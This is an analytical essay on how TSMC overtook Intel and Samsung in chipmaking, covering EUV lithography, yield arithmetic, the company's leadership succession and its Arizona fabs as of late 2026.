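The older machines use light with a wavelength of 193nm. With a film of water between the lens and the wafer, they reach a numerical aperture of 1.35, so the narrowest line they can print is 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5nm. The EUV machines of the time had a numerical aperture of only 0.33, according to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*, but the shorter wavelength still lowered the limit to about 10nm. The finest wires in TSMC's 7nm process are roughly 20nm wide, which is too narrow for a single exposure at 193nm but easy to print with EUV.

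Chipmakers can get around the older limit by printing a layer in several passes. At 20nm TSMC used two masks, each with half the pattern. It printed and etched one set of lines, coated the wafer again, and printed the other set in the gaps. Another method coats the sides of each printed line and then removes the line, which leaves two narrower lines in its place, or four if the process is repeated.

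Each pass requires more coating, etching and cleaning, and gives engineers another chance to misalign the pattern or contaminate the wafer. IEEE's *Integrated circuit yield* gives the simplest formula for the damage:

Y = exp(−A × D)

Y is the yield, A the area of the chip in square centimetres, and D the number of defects per square centimetre. At D = 0.1, a 1 cm² chip, about the size of a phone processor, has a yield of 90%. An 8 cm² chip, about the size of a large AI processor, has a yield of 45%. The formula assumes that defects fall at random. Real defects tend to cluster, so several often land on the same chip, and yields are somewhat higher than the formula predicts.

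Suppose each pass adds 0.002 defects per cm², and ten layers need four passes each. The 40 passes add 0.08 to the defect density D, which by itself reduces the yield of an 8 cm² chip to 53%. If one EUV pass replaces each group of four and also adds 0.002, the ten layers add only 0.02, which by itself reduces the yield to 85%.

Early passes with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light were expensive and prone to defects. Air and glass absorb the light, so the machines work in a vacuum and focus it with mirrors. For years, their light sources were too weak to expose wafers quickly. A chipmaker planning its 7nm generation around 2015 had to guess when the machines would be ready.

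### The race from 10nm to 5nm

In July 2015 Intel postponed its 10nm process, the successor to 14nm, to the second half of 2017, and in April 2018 it postponed volume production again, to 2019. Brian Krzanich, then chief executive, blamed the number of patterning passes.

Intel had aimed to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area as at 14nm, without EUV. Its paper at the 2017 International Electron Devices Meeting, the industry's main technical conference, described wires whose centres were as little as 36nm apart, compared with 40nm in TSMC's 7nm process. Splitting each line in two with the older light works down to about 40nm in practice, so TSMC could print these layers by doubling the lines, while Intel had to quadruple them. In the same generation, Intel also introduced cobalt wiring and moved the transistor's electrical contact.

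TSMC's first 7nm process used only the older deep-ultraviolet light. *TSMC's Roadmap Full, But Thin* (Merritt, 2018) reported in May 2018 that the process was in volume production. That autumn, new phones from Apple and Huawei contained chips made with it. TSMC's *2018 Annual Report* puts the company "at least a full year ahead" of any other chipmaker.

Samsung would have disputed TSMC's claim of a year's lead. It had chosen EUV for its first 7nm process, and announced on 18 October 2018 that production had begun, only about six months after TSMC's. But the first phone with one of these chips, Samsung's own Galaxy Note 10, did not go on sale until August 2019, so TSMC's claim is about right for products that people could buy. Samsung's choice of EUV had looked reasonable beforehand. *Apple Talks About Sole Sourcing from TSMC* (Patterson, 2017) quotes an analyst who expected Samsung to be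 very competitive once 7nm production moved to EUV.

GlobalFoundries, a pure-play foundry formed from AMD's old fabs, stopped work on 7nm indefinitely on 27 August 2018 because it did not expect enough orders to pay for the investment. AMD moved its 7nm chips to TSMC and launched server processors containing them in August 2019. Intel did not launch a 10nm server processor until April 2021.

TSMC introduced EUV with a second version of its 7nm process, which began volume production in the second quarter of 2019. Shilov (2019), in *TSMC*, reports that this version used EUV on up to four layers and fitted 15 to 20% more transistors into the same area. TSMC (2019) said yields were already similar to those of the first version, and called this the first EUV process to deliver "customer products" in high volume. That claim covers only chips made for customers, and Samsung's own EUV chip had reached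 shops two months earlier.

The company had already started building a fab in Tainan for 5nm, which would use EUV much more widely. Production began in 2020. That August, *'Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm'* (Cutress, 2020) reported 0.10 to 0.11 defects per cm² for 5nm. The 7nm process had reached 0.09 after three quarters of volume production, so the title is true only if the two processes are compared at the same stage of development. Cutress partly credits EUV, since one EUV step could replace four older ones. The figures are TSMC's own, but Apple was soon selling large numbers of phones and laptops with 5nm chips.

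On 23 July 2020, Intel told investors that a defect had put yields on its 7nm process about a year behind plan and that products would be about six months late. Its chief executive, Bob Swan, said Intel might use other companies' fabs. The first chips made on the 7nm process went on sale only in December 2023, after Intel had renamed it Intel 4.

Samsung also had trouble. Korean press reports in 2021 put its 5nm yield below 50%. By the formula above, a 50% yield on a 1 cm² chip implies about 0.69 defects per cm², more than six times TSMC's figure. The reports relied on unnamed sources and the chips were not identical, so the ratio is very rough. Qualcomm moved its leading phone processors from Samsung back to TSMC in 2022.

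Process names make Intel look further behind than it was. The table compares transistor densities, using Intel's own figure for its process and outside estimates for Samsung's and TSMC's. The figure for TSMC's second 7nm version comes from applying Shilov's percentages to the figure for the first.

| Process | First products in volume | Millions of transistors per mm² | EUV |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC 7nm | 2018 | 91 | No |
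| Samsung 7nm | 2019 | 95 | Yes |
| Intel 10nm | 2019 | 101 | No |
| TSMC 7nm, second version | 2019 | 105–109 | Up to four layers |
| Samsung 5nm | Late 2020 | 127 | Yes |
| TSMC 5nm | 2020 | 138–171 | Yes |

Intel's 10nm process was slightly denser than TSMC's first 7nm process but reached the market more than a year later. Estimates of the density of TSMC's 5nm process vary widely, because analysts who later measured its circuits found them less compact than TSMC's announcements had implied. Even by the lowest estimate, it was much denser than anything Intel was selling in 2020. These densities are for ideal blocks of circuitry, and finished chips are usually less dense.

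### Why TSMC got ahead

Much of Intel's delay came from attempting too much at once with its 10nm process. When that process failed, Intel had to keep selling improved versions of 14nm. TSMC increased density slightly more between 16nm and 7nm than Intel did between 14nm and 10nm, but it did so in two steps, of about 1.8 and 1.7 times, with its own 10nm process in between. Its engineers could fix the problems of the first step, and customers could buy chips made with it, before the second began.

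This doesn't explain why Samsung fell behind, since Samsung also had a 10nm process in 2017. The timing of EUV seems more important in its case. TSMC first used EUV on a few layers of a process that already worked, so it could learn to run the machines while the original 7nm process supplied its customers. Samsung's 7nm customers had to wait for EUV to work. But caution about EUV can't explain why Intel failed at 10nm, because Intel avoided EUV there too. TSMC's advantage over both companies was that it changed fewer things at a time.

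High customer volume made this approach easier. Apple needed enormous numbers of a better chip every autumn, and its chips were small. At 0.5 defects per cm², the yield is 61% for a 1 cm² chip but 2% for an 8 cm² chip. A phone maker can therefore buy chips from a new process while the foundry's engineers are still reducing defects. Filling fabs with many customers' wafers also spread the cost. GlobalFoundries' withdrawal from 7nm is good evidence that too little volume could force a foundry out. But Intel fell behind while selling hundreds of millions of processors a year, so volume alone was not enough.

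Samsung's conflict of interest hurt its foundry business less than people often suppose, because Apple and Qualcomm were willing to buy from a competitor whose process was good enough. The conflict did give Apple a reason to leave, and losing Apple's orders reduced Samsung's volume. But Apple went back to Samsung in 2015, when Samsung had the better process ready first, and Qualcomm bought from Samsung for years even though Samsung designed competing phone processors.

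Engineers changing companies probably helped Samsung more than TSMC. Liang Mong-song, a senior TSMC researcher, left in 2009 and joined Samsung in 2011. TSMC sued him, and in 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of that year. His work may partly explain how Samsung reached 14nm so quickly, though skipping 20nm would also have saved it time. TSMC gained people too, including Lo Wei-jen, who came from Intel in 2004 and helped lead its research in these years. These moves don't explain why Samsung fell behind again at 7nm and 5nm.

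TSMC most likely passed Intel and Samsung because steady phone orders and small technical steps together let it introduce a better process almost every year. That would probably have been enough to beat Samsung, but passing Intel as early as 2018 also required Intel to make a serious mistake.

### The position in late 2026

TSMC has continued to introduce big changes one at a time. At 3nm, in 2022, Samsung adopted a new transistor design called gate-all-around, in which the gate surrounds the channel that carries the current. TSMC waited until 2nm, which entered mass production in late 2025. According to *A Brief History of TSMC Through 2025* (Nenni, 2025), 2nm is 10 to 15% faster than 3nm, or uses 25 to 30% less power. TSMC's next process, A16, will supply power through the back of the wafer, which leaves more room for signal wires on the front. Nenni expected it in 2026 or 2027.

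Intel introduced both changes together in 18A and had it in production in 2025. This time the bolder approach has gone much better, perhaps because Intel had first tested backside power separately with its older transistors. In the yield estimates from summer 2026, 18A was only slightly behind TSMC's 2nm, and Samsung's 2nm was far behind both. TSMC still leads in density. The research firm TechInsights estimated in 2025 that TSMC's 2nm process would fit about 313 million transistors per mm², compared with 238 million for 18A and 231 million for Samsung's 2nm.

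TSMC had a record 72.5% of foundry sales in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) gives Samsung 5.9% and SMIC, China's largest foundry, 5.4%. These shares leave out the chips Intel makes for itself. With those included, Intel's foundry division outsold Samsung's, which brought in $3.26 billion that quarter.

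TSMC's revenue rose 41.2% from a year earlier to $46.72 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The company forecasts $52.3 billion to $54.3 billion for the fourth quarter, according to Nordqvist (2026), in *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. The 2nm process provided 8% of wafer revenue, up from 3% in the second quarter, according to Yang Liang (杨亮, 2026), in *台积电 2026 年第三季度净利润 7630.6 亿元新台币，同比增长 68.7%*. That 8% was more than $3 billion, roughly what Samsung's whole foundry business had earned in the previous quarter. The 3nm process provided 33%, 5nm 28% and 7nm 10%, so 7nm and more advanced processes brought in 79% of wafer revenue.

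New processes still lower TSMC's margins at first. Its gross margin fell from 67.7% to 66.4% in the third quarter, which Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes to growing 2nm shipments. Even so, the margin was more than 20 percentage points higher than when Williams came to dinner.

AI chips account for much of the recent growth, but TSMC's quarterly results don't show exactly how much because they group AI chips with processors for PCs and ordinary servers under "high-performance computing". Wei told investors in January 2026 that AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models in data centres, had brought in a high-teens percentage of revenue in 2025. The share has probably risen since. 金融界's *TrendForce：二季度全球前十大晶圆代工厂合计产值接近534.9亿美元 再创新高* (2026) reports that TrendForce credits AI server chips with keeping TSMC's 5nm and 3nm lines full in the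 second quarter.

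## The Hsinchu headquarters and the succession from Morris Chang to C.C. Wei

TSMC still has its headquarters and most of its process research in Hsinchu, but its chipmaking outgrew the science park long ago. Its 5nm and 3nm lines are in Tainan, about 200 km to the south. Chang's successors have had to decide how far from Hsinchu to build its fabs, and they have gone as far as Arizona, where Chang expected chipmaking to be too expensive to compete.

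### What TSMC does in Hsinchu

In July 2023 TSMC opened a research centre in Hsinchu and planned to move more than 7,000 staff into it. In late 2025 the company began making 2nm chips at two sites, one nearby in Baoshan and the other in Kaohsiung, in the far south. Hsinchu also has several older fabs for chips that don't need a recent process.

| Site | Main work in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hsinchu | Headquarters, research, 2nm, older processes |
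| Taichung | 7nm and 28nm, with 1.4nm fabs under construction |
| Tainan | 3nm, 5nm, older processes |
| Kaohsiung | 2nm |
| Phoenix, Arizona | 4nm |
| Kumamoto, Japan | 12nm to 28nm |
| Nanjing, China | 16nm and 28nm |

A new process is still unfinished when engineers hand it to a fab. A wafer goes through more than a thousand steps over about three months, and a fault in an early step may not show up until a test weeks later. The people who designed the step know which settings they can safely change, but they often need to see the machine and the damaged wafers. If the process needs 60 corrections, one after another, and distance adds a day to each, it will be two months late.

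The research centre and the first fab to make a new generation of chips can be on different campuses. TSMC first made 7nm chips in volume in Taichung, and 5nm and 3nm chips in Tainan. In a speech in April 2021, Chang said that Taiwan's high-speed railway let the company move thousands of engineers between its sites without relocating their families. The train from Hsinchu to Tainan takes little more than an hour. TSMC's site in Phoenix is 15 hours behind Taiwan and more than ten hours away by air.

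Once the first fab works, TSMC copies it, as it has long done. According to Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026), the company credits this practice with helping 2nm yields improve faster than 3nm yields did. The copies also keep an earthquake or a contaminated batch of chemicals at one site from stopping all 2nm production.

### Rick Tsai and the crisis of 2009

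Chang first stepped down as chief executive in 2005, when he was in his seventies. His successor, Rick Tsai, had worked at TSMC since 1989. Chang stayed on as chairman, usually the more powerful post in a Taiwanese company.

Tsai divided operations into one group for advanced processes and another for older ones. Chang disliked the idea because the same customers often bought both. In 1996, after McKinsey studied the question for two months and agreed with him, he had stopped a similar plan by Don Brooks, then TSMC's president. This time he did not intervene. He told Acquired that a chief executive sometimes has to make his own mistakes, as long as they don't threaten the whole company.

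Then the financial crisis hit. TSMC's revenue in the first quarter of 2009 was less than half its level a year earlier. Chang had guessed that Tsai would want to cut staff and told him to bring any layoffs to the board. Chang planned to ask the board to refuse. Tsai dismissed the 600 or 700 people with the lowest performance ratings. According to Chang, Tsai did not consult the board because he did not regard this as a layoff.

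Chang objected that the ratings, given by hundreds of supervisors, were too subjective to decide who should lose a job. Under him, a poor rating had led at worst to six months' probation, after which most people returned to their old jobs or moved to new ones. He also thought layoffs rarely saved money in a short slump, because severance cost about half a year's pay and training a replacement took at least another half-year. If the company needed the people back within a year, it saved nothing. Demand recovered within the year, so by his reasoning the dismissals were a mistake even on financial grounds.

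More than 100 of the dismissed workers protested outside Chang's home in Taipei, where 50 or 60 police officers were waiting. About a month later some of the workers came back, and around 25 slept in a nearby park. Chang's wife, Sophie, brought them breakfast at six the next morning, and they called off the march to the presidential office they had planned for that day.

TSMC was also in a dispute with Nvidia, perhaps the largest customer for its 40nm process. Too few of the chips worked, and Nvidia had a separate complaint about quality. TSMC's quality director insisted the company was not at fault, so Tsai offered no compensation. Nvidia's customers were making claims against it, and Huang proposed arbitration.

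Chang returned as chief executive in June 2009, aged 77. He offered the dismissed workers their jobs back and spent almost half of his first month or so on the Nvidia dispute. He then invited himself to dinner at Huang's house, where he offered more than $100 million to settle. He said he would not bargain, and that if Huang did not accept within 48 hours, they could go to an arbitrator. Huang accepted before the deadline.

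Nearly all of this is Chang's account, and Tsai has not published his own memoir. Tsai faced a collapse in orders, and other chipmakers were also cutting staff. He had also relied on his quality director's judgement in the Nvidia dispute. Replacing him did not quickly fix the 40nm process. Yields fell again that autumn, and TSMC did not announce that it had solved the problem until January 2010. Chang, as chairman, had also allowed the reorganisation and waited months before stepping in. But if Chang's account is correct, Tsai's decision to avoid the board is hard to defend, because Chang had told him in advance what to do.

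Chang kept Tsai at the same rank and pay, told him he was still a possible successor, and put him in charge of new businesses in solar cells and LEDs. Neither did well, and Tsai left a few years later. He went on to run MediaTek.

### Choosing Liu and Wei

After his return, Chang merged the two operations groups and created a single business development department to find new customers and markets. He first asked Mark Liu, who ran the advanced group, to lead it. Liu pointed out that he had 10,000 people reporting to him and would have only 60 or 70 in the new job. Chang thought this missed the point and compared the job to Henry Kissinger's as national security adviser, which had a small staff but more influence than the State Department.

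C.C. Wei, who ran the smaller group for older processes, accepted the job gladly. Wei was born in 1953 and has a doctorate in electrical engineering from Yale. Before joining TSMC in 1998, he worked at Texas Instruments and at Chartered, the Singaporean foundry that had copied TSMC's model. He knew manufacturing well but had little experience of marketing, and in the job he was soon negotiating with Apple.

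Chang also considered an outsider, Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Semafor's *TSMC founder Morris Chang reveals chip industry intel in new memoir* (2024) reports that Chang twice asked Huang whether he would run TSMC, and dates the invitation to 2013. Nvidia was then worth $9 billion and TSMC $91 billion, so the job would have been a large promotion. Huang declined. He would have had to leave Nvidia to accept, but TSMC's other customers might still have worried about an old rival seeing their plans.

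In November 2013 Chang made Liu and Wei joint chief executives and remained chairman. He could watch both in the job for several years, and neither could make a major change without him. This was more cautious than the handover to Tsai, who had run daily operations alone. Liu had earlier turned down the business development job, but this evidently did not rule him out.

Chang retired in June 2018, a month before he turned 87. Liu became chairman, leading the board and dealing with governments, and Wei became sole chief executive. In December 2023 Liu announced he would retire, saying he wanted more time with his family. Wei became chairman as well as chief executive in June 2024.

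TSMC did not explain in detail why it combined the two posts. Taiwanese newspapers linked Liu's departure to delays in Arizona, but neither he nor the company confirmed this. The split does not appear to have harmed the business, since TSMC kept its lead in manufacturing throughout. TSMC more likely combined the posts because dealing with governments and planning fabs had become almost the same job, especially in the United States.

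Wei turned 73 in 2026, and TSMC has not publicly named a successor. The obvious internal candidates are the two co-chief operating officers, both promoted in 2024. Y.J. Mii made his career in research and joined from IBM in 1994. Y.P. Chyn, also spelled Chin, runs manufacturing and is the former ITRI engineer who joined in 1987. In September 2026 Chyn received a national award for industrial technology, which Focus Taiwan's *TSMC executive says 'no shortcuts' to chipmaking excellence* (2026) calls one of Taiwan's most prestigious. Both have been at TSMC for more than 30 years, so either might lead the company for only a fairly short time.

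### Chang's case against American fabs

Chang has argued for years that advanced chipmaking depends on having the right people, and that Taiwan has more of them. In *Can semiconductor manufacturing return to the US?*, a 2022 Brookings Institution podcast interview, he said that America had plenty of manufacturing talent until the early 1970s. After that, able people moved into chip design, finance and later the internet, which paid better. He thought this was good for the United States but bad for any attempt to make chips there.

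Low staff turnover is part of his argument. If 5% of the workforce leaves every year, people stay for 20 years on average, and at 20% they stay for five. Much of what they learn about a process is never written down, so new staff at a fab with high turnover have to keep relearning it. Chang has also said that when a machine breaks down at one in the morning, engineers in Taiwan repair it at two, while in America they get to it the next day.

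Chang doubted that TSMC could solve the problem by sending managers abroad. Asia Times' *TSMC founder doubts US competence in chip making* (2021) reports his comment that computers of different brands can often be connected, "but not people".

Chang's best evidence was a fab that TSMC had run for 25 years near Portland. He places it in Oregon, though it is across the river in Camas, Washington. TSMC expected its costs to match Taiwan's, and Chang called the early years "a series of ugly surprises". The company changed the managers and engineers and sent people from Taiwan. Performance improved, but the same product still cost about 50% more to make than in Taiwan. TSMC kept the fab because it made money, but did not expand it.

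From this, Chang concluded that American subsidies for chipmaking would be "a very expensive exercise in futility". He accepted that output would rise somewhat, but expected the chips to cost too much to compete in world markets. He also assumed there would be no war over Taiwan, which set aside the main reason American officials gave for wanting the fabs. If there were a war, he said, America would have more than chips to worry about. In March 2023, according to the Taipei Times (2023), he said he had underestimated the cost gap and that an American fab cost at least twice as much to operate.

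### The Arizona fabs so far

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in 2020 as a $12 billion project. In 2023 it postponed production by about a year because it could not find enough skilled workers to install the equipment, which seemed to support Chang's view. Volume production of 4nm chips began in late 2024. The City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* describes the yields as comparable to those in Taiwan.

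At a ceremony in Phoenix on 4 December 2026, Tim Cook said that TSMC's Arizona fab would make more than 100 million chips for Apple by the end of the year, according to *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure* (Deutscher, 2026). AMD has shipped millions of processors made there. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the fab was already contributing to TSMC's profits by July.

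Chang was therefore too pessimistic about whether an American fab could work well. The yields are weaker evidence about American workers, because in 2024 about half of the 2,200 people at the site had moved from Taiwan. TSMC has shown that it can transfer a mature process along with many of the people who know it, but it hasn't yet had to run the fab with a mostly local workforce.

Chang may still be right about cost. TSMC does not publish separate production costs for Arizona, but its profit margins are some evidence. TSMC (2025) told investors that overseas fabs, mainly the one in Arizona, reduced its gross margin by slightly more than one percentage point in the second quarter of 2025, though savings and busier fabs partly offset this. That October, it forecast that new overseas fabs would reduce the margin by two to three points at first and three to four points later, according to a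 transcript from the investment service Stock Alarm.

These reductions look small partly because the overseas fabs are small. At a gross margin of 67%, a wafer that sells for $100 costs $33 to make. If it cost twice as much to make in Arizona and sold for the same price, the company's margin would fall by two points once overseas fabs provided about 6% of revenue. If it cost 50% more, the same drop would require about 12%. It is hard to tell which of Chang's estimates is closer without knowing the overseas fabs' share of revenue.

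By the same arithmetic, TSMC can now afford a fab that is expensive to run, because at double the cost it would still make $34 on the $100 wafer. In 2010, when the company's gross margin was 45%, the same wafer would have cost $55 to make in Taiwan and $110 in America, and TSMC would have lost $10 on it. Customers are also willing to pay extra. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in 2025 that chips from Arizona cost her company 5 to 20% more than chips from Taiwan. Chang's view that the costs would make American fabs uncompetitive depended on customers having cheaper alternatives. At present, most of them could get a comparable chip for less only from TSMC's own fabs in Taiwan.

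Public money covered a small part of TSMC's investment in Arizona. The American government awarded the company $6.6 billion in grants, plus tax credits, towards three fabs expected to cost $65 billion. The planned investment has since grown to $265 billion. At the December ceremony President Trump put it at $365 billion, after Wei spoke of another $100 billion. Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026) reports the company's explanation that Wei meant money already announced in July, though the White House stood by the larger figure.

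Most of that investment is still to come. The planned site has 12 fabs and packaging plants and a research centre, but only one fab is in production. TSMC aims to start 3nm production at the second fab in the second half of 2027, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026) reports that TSMC brought the target forward from 2028 because American customers asked it to hurry. That would still be almost five years after 3nm production began in Tainan. The third fab is due to make 2nm chips by the end of the decade, and the fifth has no public production date.

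Policy explains some of this gap, because Taiwan's government has said that TSMC's overseas fabs must stay two generations behind its best process at home. The company expects eventually to have about 30% of its capacity for 2nm and more advanced chips in Arizona. That would be far more than the "somewhat" Chang predicted, but most of the capacity would stay in Taiwan.

TSMC is now looking beyond Arizona. Wei said in October 2026 that a team was assessing sites in Texas and that the company was in talks with Terafab, a chip factory project there. 信報財經新聞's *台積電第三季多賺68% 正評估德州建廠可能* (2026) reports that he was open to a partnership but insisted that TSMC run the fab.

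### Limits in Taiwan

In June 2026, reporters asked Wei about South Korea's plans for a chipmaking cluster and Arizona's efforts to attract suppliers. He said neither matched Taiwan's supply chain, according to Chen (2026) in *TSMC chairman dismisses rival cluster pushes, says Taiwan's supply chain remains unmatched*. Wei has an obvious interest in reassuring a Taiwanese audience that TSMC is not leaving. Still, a fab needs chemicals, spare parts and repair crews at short notice, and suppliers have spent decades setting up near TSMC's sites in Taiwan. Arizona had few such suppliers when construction began there.

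Eight days later Wei was less confident. He said talent was TSMC's worst shortage and that he was worried about water. InfoQuest (2026), a Thai news agency, lists these among the "five shortages" that have long troubled Taiwanese industry, along with land, electricity and labour. Chipmakers in Hsinchu had trucked in water during the 2021 drought. President Lai Ching-te told Wei the government had nearly finished connecting the island's reservoirs, so that wet areas could supply dry ones.

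TSMC has already moved some of its most advanced work away from Hsinchu because it had trouble getting land. In 2023 the company dropped plans for a site in Longtan, a branch of the Hsinchu Science Park, after residents objected to losing their homes and farmland. It chose Taichung for its 1.4nm process instead. According to a Taiwanese newspaper report cited by TrendForce, four fabs there could become the world's largest centre for making AI chips. The same newspaper expected 1.4nm production to stay centred in Taiwan, but TSMC has since included the process in its plans for Phoenix, without giving a date.

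Moving to another part of Taiwan eases the shortage of land, but not of electricity or staff. TSMC used about 8% of Taiwan's power in 2023, and each new generation of EUV-based production needs more. Fabs across the island also recruit from the same small population. Taiwan has eased its work-permit rules to attract foreign specialists.

The Arizona site will worsen TSMC's shortage of experienced people before easing it. The site employed more than 3,500 people in mid-2026 and is eventually supposed to employ 18,000. TSMC can train technicians locally, but it also needs managers who know how its fabs work and can lead people from another country. Co-COO Y.J. Mii described a shortage of such managers in September (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's overseas expansion faces talent management gap, says co-COO Y.J. Mii*). Chang had warned about the same problem five years earlier.
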